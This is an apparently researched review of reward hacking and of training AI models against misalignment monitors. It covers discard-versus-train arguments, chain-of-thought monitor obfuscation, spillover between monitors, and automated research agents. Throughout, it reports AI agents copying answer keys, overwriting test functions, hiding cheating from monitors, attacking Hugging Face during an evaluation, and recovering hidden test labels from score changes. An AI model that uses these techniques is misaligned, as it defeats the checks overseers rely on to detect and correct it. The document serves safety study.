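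Copying may not explain all of the 32-point difference. The agents had neither the answers nor their tools in the clean runs, and Wahi had to add an instruction to stop some agents from repeatedly trying to use the missing tools. Each score also comes from a single run, and most of the sets have fewer than 20 cases.

Wahi discovered the copying by accident. One of the 47 cases had a faulty answer key, which required the agent to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No honest reviewer would do that, so a perfect score meant the agent had seen the key. Wahi now recommends planting such a case in every test set and investigating any perfect score before trusting it. An agent that copied selectively could avoid detection by getting the planted case wrong.

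Some evaluations use only tasks that can't be solved honestly, so any pass is a hack and the researchers don't need hidden tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Rates like these are useful for comparing models, but they probably overstate how often models cheat on ordinary work, as EvilGenie's faulty problems suggest.

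In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured cheating on solvable tasks by planting the solution in one of the files the agent can access. The tasks are text games such as Wordle, in which the player has to guess a word. The software records a hack whenever the agent opens the file with the solution. This method needs no judge, but it also counts as hacking any case where the agent opens the file and ignores what it finds.

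Across 12 models, agents opened the solution file in an average of 12.7% of three-game sessions, ranging from 0% for GPT-5.4 to 56.3% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate experiments that also included bugs the agent could exploit, explicit instructions not to hack reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. Most models also hacked more as the games got harder. If coding agents behave the same way, hacking could explain part of the growth in SpecBench's gap.

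Agents may also target the scoring system instead of the answers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked rather than stealing answer keys.

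## Discarding models that fail a test versus training them to pass it

A developer who catches a model reward hacking can add the test to training and penalise the model whenever it fails, or they can discard the model, train a new one differently and test that. Either way, every model they release will have passed the test, but the chance that a released model is safe can be very different between the two approaches.

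Matt MacDermott compared the two options in March 2025, in his post on validating against a misalignment detector. In his thought experiment, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to get around, because a small change to the parameters of any misaligned model that fails can produce one that passes but is still misaligned.

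### Where the 50% and the 10% come from

Suppose the developer trains 1,000 models, picking an idea at random each time.

| | Aligned | Misaligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Fail | 10 | 810 | 820 |

A developer who discards failures and retries ends up with a random model from the top row, so it has a 50% chance of being aligned. It makes no difference how many failures came first, since each attempt is independent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds:

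$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = 1.$$

The first factor after the equals sign, here 9, is the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly a pass favours the aligned models.

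If the developer trains on the test, the models that pass are no longer a random sample of those that would have passed anyway. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and each of the 810 misaligned models that fail is close to a misaligned model that passes. MacDermott therefore expects training to make them pass without making them aligned. All 1,000 models would then pass, and 100 of them would be aligned, the same 10% the developer started with. He doesn't claim to have proved this, because nobody can say for certain how a penalty will affect training.

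He also gives an everyday version, in which two people each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed does speak French. The other advertises the sentence and the prize on a poster, and a passer-by wins by looking up the translation.

### What the test can still measure

A random run passes 18% of the time, so a developer who discards failing models needs about 5.6 runs on average (1/0.18). About one in seven such developers will need more than ten.

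Discarding models that fail the test raises the chance that the released model is aligned from 10% to 50%, but the test results can't show this. Every released model has passed, so the pass rate among them is 100% even though half are misaligned. The pass rate is also 100% after training models to pass the test.

To see the difference, the developer needs a second test. Suppose it is as accurate as the first, makes its errors independently, and is not used to train or choose models.

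| Strategy | Released models that are aligned | Pass rate on the first test | Pass rate on the untouched test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release any model | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| Discard failures and retry | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Train on the first test | 10% | 100% | 18% |

The untouched test separates the last two strategies. A developer who knows the test's error rates can also calculate the share of aligned models by subtracting 10 percentage points from the pass rate and dividing the result by 0.8.

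The table gives averages over many releases, but a developer with one model gets a single pass or fail. If a model from the discard strategy fails the second test, its chance of being aligned drops to 10%, and the sensible response is to discard it too. A developer who always does this needs about 11 runs per release, and 90% of the released models are aligned. But every released model has now passed both tests, so the developer would need a third test to confirm the 90% figure.

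The first test also has to stay out of training, and deciding to keep it out is not enough to ensure that. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several times when Anthropic exposed its models' chain of thought (CoT), their written reasoning, to the oversight signal used in training. One technical error went unnoticed for a long time and affected models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6 training episodes. With Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to keep the reasoning out of training. Anyone who believed the reasoning had been kept out would have put too much trust in a check of it that found no problems.

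### Searching instead of retrying at random

Real developers try variations on the ideas that scored well rather than picking ideas at random, and they usually want the highest score they can get, not just a pass. MacDermott acknowledges this, but argues from experience with ordinary machine learning that choosing models by a score overfits to that score far less than training on it does.

Some overfitting still happens. *Performance Analysis*, a machine-learning course text, points out that developers who train hundreds of models and keep adjusting them to improve the validation score gradually adapt their whole process to the validation data.

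In the thought experiment, adapting to the test would let more of the misaligned models pass. The next table keeps the other numbers fixed.

| Misaligned models that pass | Average runs per release | Released models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random retries) | 5.6 | 50% |
| 20% | 3.7 | 33% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 10% |

At the bottom of the table, discarding models that fail the test is no better than training them on it. The search also takes less compute as its results get worse, which could easily be mistaken for progress.

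Suppose the share of runs that pass rises from 18% to 27%. If it rose because 21% of the ideas now work, about 71% of released models will be aligned, but if it rose because misaligned models pass twice as often, only 33% will be. The pass rate on the first test is the same in both cases, whereas 67% of the released models would pass an untouched second test in the better case and 37% in the worse one.

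### Ideas that fail together

The 50% figure also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, but they will often come from the same people and use similar models and data. As an extreme case, suppose alignment is either easy, so that every idea works, or hard, so that none does. If there's a 10% chance that it's easy, a single run still has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, but retrying with other ideas can't raise that chance.

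| First model to pass | Chance it is aligned, independent ideas | Chance it is aligned, all-or-nothing ideas |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 50% | 10% |
| Third | 50% | 1.2% |

Each failure is now evidence that alignment is hard. If it is hard, a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a misaligned model that passes by luck. Across all cases, only 10% of released models are aligned, the same as when the developer trains on the test. If the developer gives up after one failure, 50% of released models are still aligned, but the developer releases nothing 82% of the time.

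MacDermott agrees that retrying helps only when some of the ideas work and others don't. The reply to his post, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, goes further, arguing that each failure should lower the developer's opinion of both the idea behind it and the whole list. It recommends using throwaway runs to find and drop the bad ideas. This makes good use of the failures, but it also uses the test to guide the search, so it could favour ideas that produce models that fool the test.

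### Weak tests and small budgets

MacDermott also considers a pessimistic case in which only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass. Passing then raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance. He suggests that several independent tests could together be as informative as one good test.

Passing seven such tests would multiply the odds that a model is aligned by 2⁷, or 128, and raise the chance to 56%. But this could get expensive. If each test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, a developer would need about 118 training runs to get one model that passes all seven.

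Even 5.6 runs may be too many. In the reply's example, each training run costs $10 billion, and the organisation is willing to discard only a few. With three runs, the chance that none passes is 55%. If the organisation releases a failed model whenever none passes, its overall chance of releasing an aligned model is 23%. With only one run, that chance is 10%, and the test makes no difference because the organisation releases the model whether or not it passes.

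These figures weaken the case for discarding but don't make training on the test any better. MacDermott was arguing that a developer who detects misalignment can discard the model, and isn't limited to pausing AI development or training against the detector. In his example, discarding helps even with two or three runs.

### When training on the test could be better

MacDermott assumes that training on the test leaves the share of aligned models at 10%. The reply disputes this. Bayes' rule applies to any training method, but the likelihood ratio and the starting odds both depend on the method. Training on a test usually lowers the ratio, but it is still better than discarding models that fail if it raises the starting odds by a larger factor. In the example, the ratio falls from 9 to 1, so training would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50% to be the better choice.

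A test that is easy to fool may be harder to fool early in training, while the model is weak and its values are still forming. The reply describes a developer who asks a weak model whether it is aligned, retries until one says yes, and then trains that model in a way that makes it easier for honest models to become more capable. By the end of training, the model will almost certainly say it is aligned, so the question is useless as a test by then, though it may have helped at the start. The example is hypothetical and depends on having a training method that favours honest models.

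According to the reply, training also may not lead to a misaligned model that passes the test, even if one is nearby. If the rest of the training objective already favours failing models by 10 units, a 1-unit penalty for failing may change very little.

Discarding models that fail a test can be worse than not testing them at all. A mostly aligned model might admit its few small faults, while a misaligned one admits none. A test that penalised these admissions would then fail more of the aligned models, and discarding the models that failed would make the released models worse.

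*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* calculates how much training against a monitor would have to help to be worth doing. The post divides possible models into aligned models and schemers, which hide their misaligned aims. The monitor catches weak schemers at least some of the time, while strong schemers evade it. In the post's example, 30% of models are aligned, 60% are weak schemers and 10% are strong schemers.

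If training removes only the weak schemers, aligned models and strong schemers keep their 3:1 ratio. The chance of an aligned model rises to 75%, but the chance of a strong schemer, whose scheming nobody can detect, also rises, from 10% to 25%. A commenter on the post points out that restarting training whenever the monitor catches a schemer has the same effect, if the attempts are independent. To avoid raising the chance of a strong schemer, the developer would have to stop after a failure and release nothing.

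Training does better than a filter if it turns some would-be schemers into aligned models. The post defines $R$ as the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. The chance of a strong schemer doesn't increase if

$$R \ge 1 + \frac{P(\text{weak schemer})}{P(\text{aligned})},$$

which is 3 in this example. In MacDermott's example, counting the misaligned models that pass as strong schemers, $R$ would have to be at least 9.1. If training works as he expects, the ratio goes from 100:90 to 100:900, so $R$ is 0.1.

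According to this formula, the more often a monitor catches schemers across different checkpoints, the less willing a developer should be to train on it, because training could turn each weak schemer into a strong one. This is surprising, since more examples should also make training more effective.

The formula is only useful to someone who can estimate $R$. The post suggests training against some monitors and measuring the result with others. A critic in the comments doubts that researchers have enough uncorrelated monitors to do this, and objects that training on a monitor makes it useless for measurement. The post's author replies that losing a monitor can be acceptable for failures that are frequent and individually minor, such as a model deliberately underperforming, since seeing the same failure repeatedly is of little use. A lot of reward hacking is also frequent and individually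 minor.

### How much to hold out

Zvi Mowshowitz takes the strictest position in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or on any technique for analysing that process, because they need the technique to find out when the model is misbehaving.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) sets out several views on whether to train models against monitors. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argues that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on a model's internal activations. Bronson Schoen answers that the important thing is to keep a detector out of training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and then the activations. If they train on the activations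 and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may just have learned to hide it there. Nanda replies that there are many ways to examine activations, so if training breaks one kind of probe, another may still work.

The two sides may be closer than they sound, since both want a measurement that still works after training. They disagree about whether two methods of reading the same activations would fail independently. The second test in the earlier table could measure the difference between strategies only because its errors were independent of the first test's.

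The post leans towards training on some proxies, perhaps many, and keeping others for evaluation. In the comments, its author doubts that a held-out measure is as essential for alignment as it is in ordinary machine learning, noting that parents don't usually avoid teaching a child how to behave in some situations just to test the child there later. The author admits that the analogy isn't clean, and would accept evaluation signals more correlated with training if that allowed developers to train out much more bad behaviour.

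The analogy supports the claim that training can work without a held-out measure, but not that a developer would know whether it had worked. Parents also see their children in many situations they never prepared them for, which serve as held-out tests.

The post is more willing to train against reward hacking than against scheming, and says that developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming. One commenter objects that if developers train on the written reasoning to fix everyday problems, they can't then rely on it to reveal scheming.

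Other people in the debate don't see a sharp line between training and selection. One commenter ranks four responses to a detector's warning, from the most pressure on the model to hide its misbehaviour to the least:

- Penalise the warning directly in training.
- Adjust the training method until the warnings become rarer, without training on them.
- Find out what went wrong inside the model and fix the cause.
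- Stop, and eventually try a completely different approach.

The same commenter would train on almost no detectors, use some to improve the training method, and keep the best to warn people if alignment isn't working. Beren Millidge, whom the post also quotes, suggests giving more scrutiny to models that have had more rounds of fine-tuning, and abandoning the whole process if a model fails a held-out test.

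The ranking is a useful correction to MacDermott's sharp distinction, because repeated adjustment can come close to training on the test. But the kind of adjustment matters as well as the amount of pressure. Fixing a fault that made models misaligned raises the share of good ideas, whereas adjusting settings until the warnings stop may only raise the share of bad models that pass. Warnings are also useful only if the developer is prepared to stop when they appear.

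## Training against one monitor and measuring with another

Developers who train on one monitor and keep another for evaluation assume that the second still works after training. Nanda and Schoen disagreed about how safe that assumption is. Researchers can test it if they have an oracle that identifies which answers were hacks.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) shows why the oracle matters. The researchers trained a reasoning model to repair code and rewarded it only if the tests passed and a GPT-4o monitor flagged nothing in its chain of thought. A separate program, the oracle, restored any tests the model had edited and reran them. It labelled code as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed the originals, and this label did not affect the reward.

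The model trained against the monitor solved more problems honestly and cheated less than a model trained without it. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and by then the monitor caught almost none of it. Without the separate label, the researchers would have concluded that the cheating had stopped. The program recognises only one kind of cheating, so the true rate may have been higher.

### Ground-truth labels as a baseline

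Wong, Engels and Nanda compared real monitors with perfect and deliberately imperfect ones in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, without a chain of thought, on programming problems. An answer earned a reward of 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3 for passing the tests, but the model could replace the test function with its own. Each condition had ten runs with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems. Without a monitor, all ten runs ended with more hacks than correct answers.

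In the ground-truth condition, training used the oracle's labels, for example to subtract 3 from the reward of every hack. No monitor can label hacks more accurately, so any hacking that persists must come from the definition of a hack or from the way training uses the label. These runs set an upper bound on accuracy but not necessarily on results, because a monitor that also flags behaviour leading up to a hack could work better.

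### Monitors with random errors

To simulate less accurate monitors, the researchers flipped some of the true labels at random. Flipping 10% gives a monitor with 90% accuracy, flipping 30% gives 70%, and flipping half makes the labels useless.

They compared the simulated monitors with two real ones, a probe trained on other data about deception and a language-model judge, Qwen3-235B. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. Matching the real monitors is not a high standard, since most runs with either one ended in hacking.

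The researchers' explanation is that random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy misses one hack in ten, whatever the hack looks like. A real monitor might catch 99% of a common kind of hack and none of a rare kind. If nine hacks in ten are of the common kind, the real monitor catches 89% of hacks at first. But the rare kind always escapes the penalty, so training makes it more common, and the monitor could end up catching almost nothing.

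The size of the penalty matters too. With a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earns 0.5 nine times in ten and 3.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. Around the point where hacking usually starts to rise sharply, an honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and earns an average of 1.25 after penalties for false alarms, more than a hack. The table extends this calculation to the other monitors, using the real monitors' error rates before training.

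| Monitor | Hacks caught | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Ground truth | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Simulated, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
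| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

The probe's failure is unsurprising because it caught only half the hacks to begin with. Hacking therefore earned more reward than honesty, even if the model never learned to evade the probe. Comparing the probe with a simulated monitor of similar accuracy is a little unfair, because the simulated monitor catches more hacks.

The judge is a better test. It caught about as many hacks as the 70% monitor and flagged far fewer honest answers, so on these figures it should have done better. It did not, which suggests that its accuracy fell during training while the simulated monitor's stayed fixed.

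The averages also hide differences between problems. Under the 90% monitor, an honest attempt gets an average reward of less than 0.8 on any problem the model solves less than 20% of the time, so hacking still gets more reward on those problems. The model's average success rate at the start was 20%.

### Why filtering out every hack did not work

A developer can drop hacks from training instead of penalising them. The researchers call this screening. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs when they screened with ground-truth labels.

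The filter worked as intended. But if the model replaced the test and also solved the problem, the answer didn't count as a hack, so it stayed in training and earned full reward. Failed attempts to replace the test also stayed in.

Suppose the model writes sixteen answers to one problem. Seven replace the test, and one of those also solves the problem. The other nine leave the test alone, and two of them are correct. Screening drops the six hacks, which replace the test without solving the problem. This leaves three correct answers with a reward of 3.5 and seven wrong ones with 0.5, an average of 1.4. The only remaining answer that replaces the test is 2.1 above that average, while the nine that leave it alone are 0.23 below it on average. Training therefore makes replacing the test more likely, even though it never rewarded a hack.

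With a penalty, the six hacks stay in and earn 0.5 each. The average over all sixteen answers is then 1.06. Answers that replace the test now fall 0.13 below average, and honest answers are 0.10 above it, so training discourages replacing the test. (The numbers are invented to show the mechanism.)

Screening removes answers that replace the test when they are wrong but keeps them when they are correct, so replacing the test looks more successful than it is. Once the model replaces the test routinely, it also does so on problems it can't solve, and those answers are hacks. A label covering every answer that replaces the test would probably have worked better. The researchers drew a similar lesson and later paired screening with a monitor that raises many false alarms, to catch attempted hacks too.

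### Earlier results that looked better

The same researchers had published more encouraging preliminary results in December 2025, based on three runs per condition and 200 training steps instead of 400. Screening with true labels limited hacking to 0.9%, and penalties kept it near zero. Both methods also produced models that were better at programming than those trained in an environment without the loophole.

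Even the ranking of the monitors was different. A probe with 80% accuracy during training eliminated hacking when used as a penalty, while simulated labels with 90% accuracy allowed an average hacking rate of 15%. That average came from one bad run out of three, so it is weak evidence of which monitor was better. Similarly, if screening fails in 40% of runs, three runs will all succeed 22% of the time. The shorter training would have made success more likely, and the researchers had already noticed hacking gradually increasing under screening.

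The earlier probe also had the advantage of being trained on labelled hacks that used the same loophole, whereas the main probe in the later work was trained on unrelated examples of deception. When the researchers trained a probe on hacks from the same environment, it again suppressed hacking. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two sets of results may therefore come from how much oracle information went into each probe.

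### From oracle labels to a monitor that developers could use

Success with oracle labels shows that a penalty can work if the labels are right, but not that a developer could get such labels. To produce them, the researchers' software had to run the original tests and check whether the answer had replaced the test function. A developer who knew to check for that could close the loophole instead.

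Oracle labels also stay correct as the model changes, while a deployed monitor has to judge answers unlike those its developers tested it on. This is the main problem with training against a monitor, and results from oracle labels don't account for it.

The same caution applies to the penalties that Khalifa and colleagues tested on their arithmetic task. They reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Every penalty brought hacking below 20% while the true score kept improving, and larger penalties worked better. A developer could apply these penalties because they require only the detector for edited files, but few other tasks have such a convenient signal.

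Khalifa and colleagues also measured the effect outside the training task. Larger penalties reduced the hacking rate from 38% to 15% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on another set, LeetCodeDataset. The hacks there were hard-coded test answers rather than edited files, and a different model, GPT-5-nano, identified them. This is better evidence than the rate on the training task, because the penalty hadn't targeted that kind of hack or used that monitor. But GPT-5-nano's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are uncertain.

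Wong and colleagues also used some oracle information in the monitors they describe as realistic. They set the judge's alarm threshold using labelled hacks from the same environment, because they found it hard to calibrate otherwise. A developer facing an unknown hack wouldn't have those examples.

The researchers then applied what they had learned to two other tasks. In one, a medical chatbot could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, a model writing biographies could raise its score by inventing facts. They used lower thresholds, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or a probe for screening.

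| Task | Reduction in hacking, improved judge | Reduction in hacking, improved probe |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | 23.2 points | 22.4 points |
| Biographies | 86.2 points | 9 points |

These are reductions from the rate without a monitor. Three of the four results are good, and the researchers took the general design from a different task, so they didn't choose it because it worked best here. But they set the thresholds for the new tasks using labelled answers from those tasks. They suggest that a developer could instead use the alarm rate in the first 15 to 20 steps. That would avoid the need for labels if hacks were still rare then, but the medical model was already hacking before training.

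### Judges that took no part in training

The coding experiment shows how a developer without an oracle can go wrong by using a second judge to check the first. In three runs trained against Qwen3-235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The researchers then gave the same answers to three judges that were not used in training.

| Judge | Drop in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19% to 50% |
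| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14% to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12% to 48% |

All three judges kept out of the reward still lost at least two thirds as much accuracy as the judge used in training, so they were not independent checks. They may share the training judge's weaknesses because they read the same text with the same instructions.

Some of the drop could come from a change in the mix of answers. A judge that classifies honest answers more accurately than hacks gets less accurate as hacks become more common, even if the hacks don't change. If the starting point was the labelled validation set, where about 37% of answers were hacks, a switch to all hacks would lower GLM 5.1's accuracy by about 18 points. It would lower DeepSeek's by only 3 and Kimi's by 5, so the mix can't explain most of the drop for those two.

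GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B had almost the same accuracy on the validation set, but the models trained against GLM 5.1 hacked less and solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B. A developer choosing between the two judges before training would have had little reason to prefer GLM 5.1. Choosing it because of these results uses the oracle, although knowing that training against stronger judges leads to less hacking may be useful elsewhere.

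### Feedback spillover

Feedback spillover is the effect that training has on a measurement it didn't target. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* studies spillover from a model's final output to its chain of thought. The researchers penalised some property of the output but not of the reasoning, and the reasoning still became less informative to a monitor. Two countermeasures reduced this effect in two of three settings without hurting task performance.

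In another 2026 experiment, researchers tested for spillover between six monitors. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems scored by a single visible test, which the model could easily pass by hard-coding the answer. They subtracted a penalty from the test score in proportion to one monitor's suspicion score, which ranged from 0 to 1, and recorded the other five monitors' scores without using them in training.

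Four of the six monitors used two language models, each in one version that read only the output and another that also read the chain of thought. The weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, had an AUROC of 0.90 on example hacks, and the stronger, a DeepSeek chat model, had 0.99. The other two monitors were probes, one trained on hacks from the same kind of problem and the other on different data.

The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model while it processed the trained model's text, so a probe's score could change only if the text changed. In the experiments with Qwen3-4B, the probe read the activations of the model being trained, so its score could also change because training had changed how the model represented the same text.

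### Suspicion and separation

The researchers tracked two quantities for each monitor. The first is mean suspiciousness, $\mu_{\text{hack}}$, which is the monitor's average score on hacks. If it falls, hacks that used to score above a fixed alarm threshold may now score below it.

The second quantity, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well the monitor separates hacks from honest answers. It is the difference between the two average scores, in units of their typical spread:

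$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{hack}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{\text{hack}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{clean}}^2)/2}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ is the average score on honest answers, and the two $\sigma$ values are standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A $d'$ of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5. Unlike accuracy, neither measure depends on how common hacks are.

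The two quantities can change independently. Suppose the monitor's scores average 0.90 for hacks and 0.50 for honest answers, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, so $d'$ is 4. An alarm threshold of 0.70 catches 98% of hacks. If training lowers both averages by 0.45, $d'$ is still 4, but the old threshold catches less than 1% of hacks. Moving it to 0.25 restores the original performance, but the developer needs some reliably labeled answers from the trained model to know that 0.25 is right.

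In one run, by contrast, the researchers trained against the weaker language model, and the held-out stronger one still gave hacks high scores, but its scores for honest answers rose too. For the version that also read the chain of thought, $d'$ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. The chance that a random honest answer scores higher than a random hack therefore rose from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 5.

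The loss is even larger for a developer who accepts false alarms on 5% of honest answers. If the scores are normal with equal spread, the monitor catches 98% of hacks when $d'$ is 3.75, but only 35% when it is 1.25. Mean suspiciousness alone wouldn't have revealed this drop. The weaker monitors and the probes lost all ability to separate hacks from honest answers in this run.

### Which monitors got worse

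Most monitors also got slightly worse in the control runs, in which no monitor affected the reward. The researchers suspect this happened because the model's answers changed as it learned to hack. They subtracted the control result before attributing any loss to spillover, so that they wouldn't mistake the effects of ordinary training for evasion.

Training against a probe substantially reduced the $d'$ of the language-model monitors, perhaps by more than it reduced the other probe's $d'$. Training against the weaker language model also made the probes worse. Training against one monitor can therefore reduce the accuracy of both it and another monitor, even if the two work in very different ways.

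Spillover could also be beneficial, as training against the stronger language model seemed to make most other monitors better at separating hacks from honest answers. That model was hard to evade, and hacking took hold mainly when its penalty was low. When its suspicion scores for hacks did fall slightly, the weaker model's scores tended to fall at least as much. But most of these hacks still scored about 0.9 instead of 1.0, so we can't infer much about what would happen if training actually defeated the stronger monitor.

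In the experiment, the monitors' mean suspiciousness scores tended to fall together more than their $d'$ values did. If that pattern holds, many held-out monitors could still be useful with a different threshold. The researchers weren't sure how seriously to take the pattern.

The evidence for any particular pair of monitors is thin. The study had only a few dozen runs, with one starting model and one environment, and many error bars were wide. Some held-out monitors got worse by more than the one used in training, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also said they couldn't have predicted whether training against a probe would help or harm the language-model monitors.

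The averages for suspiciousness and $d'$ also include only runs whose hacking rate exceeded 10% at some point. This is reasonable for studying how hacks change, since a run without hacks has no $\mu_{\text{hack}}$. But it excludes the runs where the penalty worked best, so the averages don't show how often training against a given monitor would produce a hacking model that the other monitors miss. The researchers are considering a measure closer to that frequency for future work.

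### How often to check a held-out monitor

In these runs, monitors usually got worse gradually. A developer who checks a held-out monitor only at the end of training may find that it has already stopped working, or may not notice. A developer who checks throughout training is more likely to catch the decline early, but acting on the checks can make the held-out monitor part of the selection rule.

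Suppose a developer checks each training run ten times and restarts with new settings after any alarm. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of healthy runs will trigger a restart. More importantly, the surviving settings may just produce hacks that this monitor misses, and the developer couldn't tell that from the monitor's clean final readings.

Baker and colleagues point out that a reliable label for cheating would let a developer stop training before the model starts to hide it, and so get a better model that is equally safe. They also used their monitor's alarms to find and fix faults in OpenAI's training environments. Fixing only the faults that the monitor finds might gradually favour hacks that it misses, although they had no evidence of this.

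One compromise is to record the held-out readings during training but look at them only afterwards. The developer then gets the whole curve without acting on it, but can't use it to stop a bad run. Another is to use one monitor to decide when to stop, and not look at a second monitor's readings until the end. This helps only if the second monitor doesn't lose accuracy along with the first, which the spillover results give some reason to doubt.

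A developer can also test the monitor itself on a fixed set of labelled hacks from other runs. Wong and colleagues did this after a run in which a probe penalty completely prevented hacking. During the run, the share of answers the probe flagged fell from about 60%, all of them false alarms, to almost none. Judging by the training log, the probe seemed to have become more accurate. But the share of stored hacks from earlier runs that it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%, so it would probably have missed many hacks if they had appeared later.

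That test works for a probe that reads the activations of the model being trained, because those activations change even when the stored text stays the same. A fixed language-model judge would give the stored answers essentially the same scores at every checkpoint, even if it judged new answers badly. To test that judge, the developer needs fresh answers from the current model and a way to label them correctly.

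## Automated alignment researchers and their held-out benchmarks

AI agents that do research can try hundreds of training methods in the time a person needs to try a few. With so many scored methods to choose from, it matters even more which measurements stay held out. Anthropic ran two large experiments with such agents in 2026. Both kept the test answers from the agents, but the scores still influenced which methods the agents pursued.

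### Nine agents and a scoring server

The first experiment, from April 2026, was about weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe the work in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises it.

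In the main task, the strong model had to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR),

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and training on correct labels would give 80%, a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

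Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues removed all labels from the agents' workspaces. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. Agents could do this as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues describe the test set as "essentially" a validation set.

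The agents also found ways to game the score that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On a mathematics task, where the model had to judge whether a solution was right, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher.
- On a coding task, agents ran the programs against tests to find out which were correct. They also worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were more often right.
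- Some agents trained copies of a model with many random seeds, kept the copy with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.
- Some recovered individual test labels from changes in the score.

Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected. A test on a different distribution would not have exposed the shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data, because they worked on that distribution too.

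### Recovering labels from scores

A server can reveal individual labels even if it returns only an overall score. Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. An agent submits its predictions, changes one of them and submits again. Whether the score rises or falls shows which answer is right. With the accuracies in the example above, each change moves the PGR by 0.005. By repeating this for each question, the agent would recover every label after 1,001 submissions.

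Changing several predictions at once is faster. If an agent changes two and the score rises by two steps, both new answers are right. But each submission returns one of at most 1,001 scores, which is just under 10 bits of information, so recovering 1,000 unknown labels takes at least 101 submissions.

An agent can raise its score without recovering all the labels. In the experiment, agents recovered the labels for the five predictions they estimated were least certain. In the example, five labels would add only about 0.01 to the PGR. But if the model was guessing on 100 questions, recovering those labels would correct about 50 answers and add 0.25, which is more than the two researchers achieved in a week.

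Hiding the label file doesn't prevent this, because the agent never has to open it. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was too low to be practical.

### Results on new data

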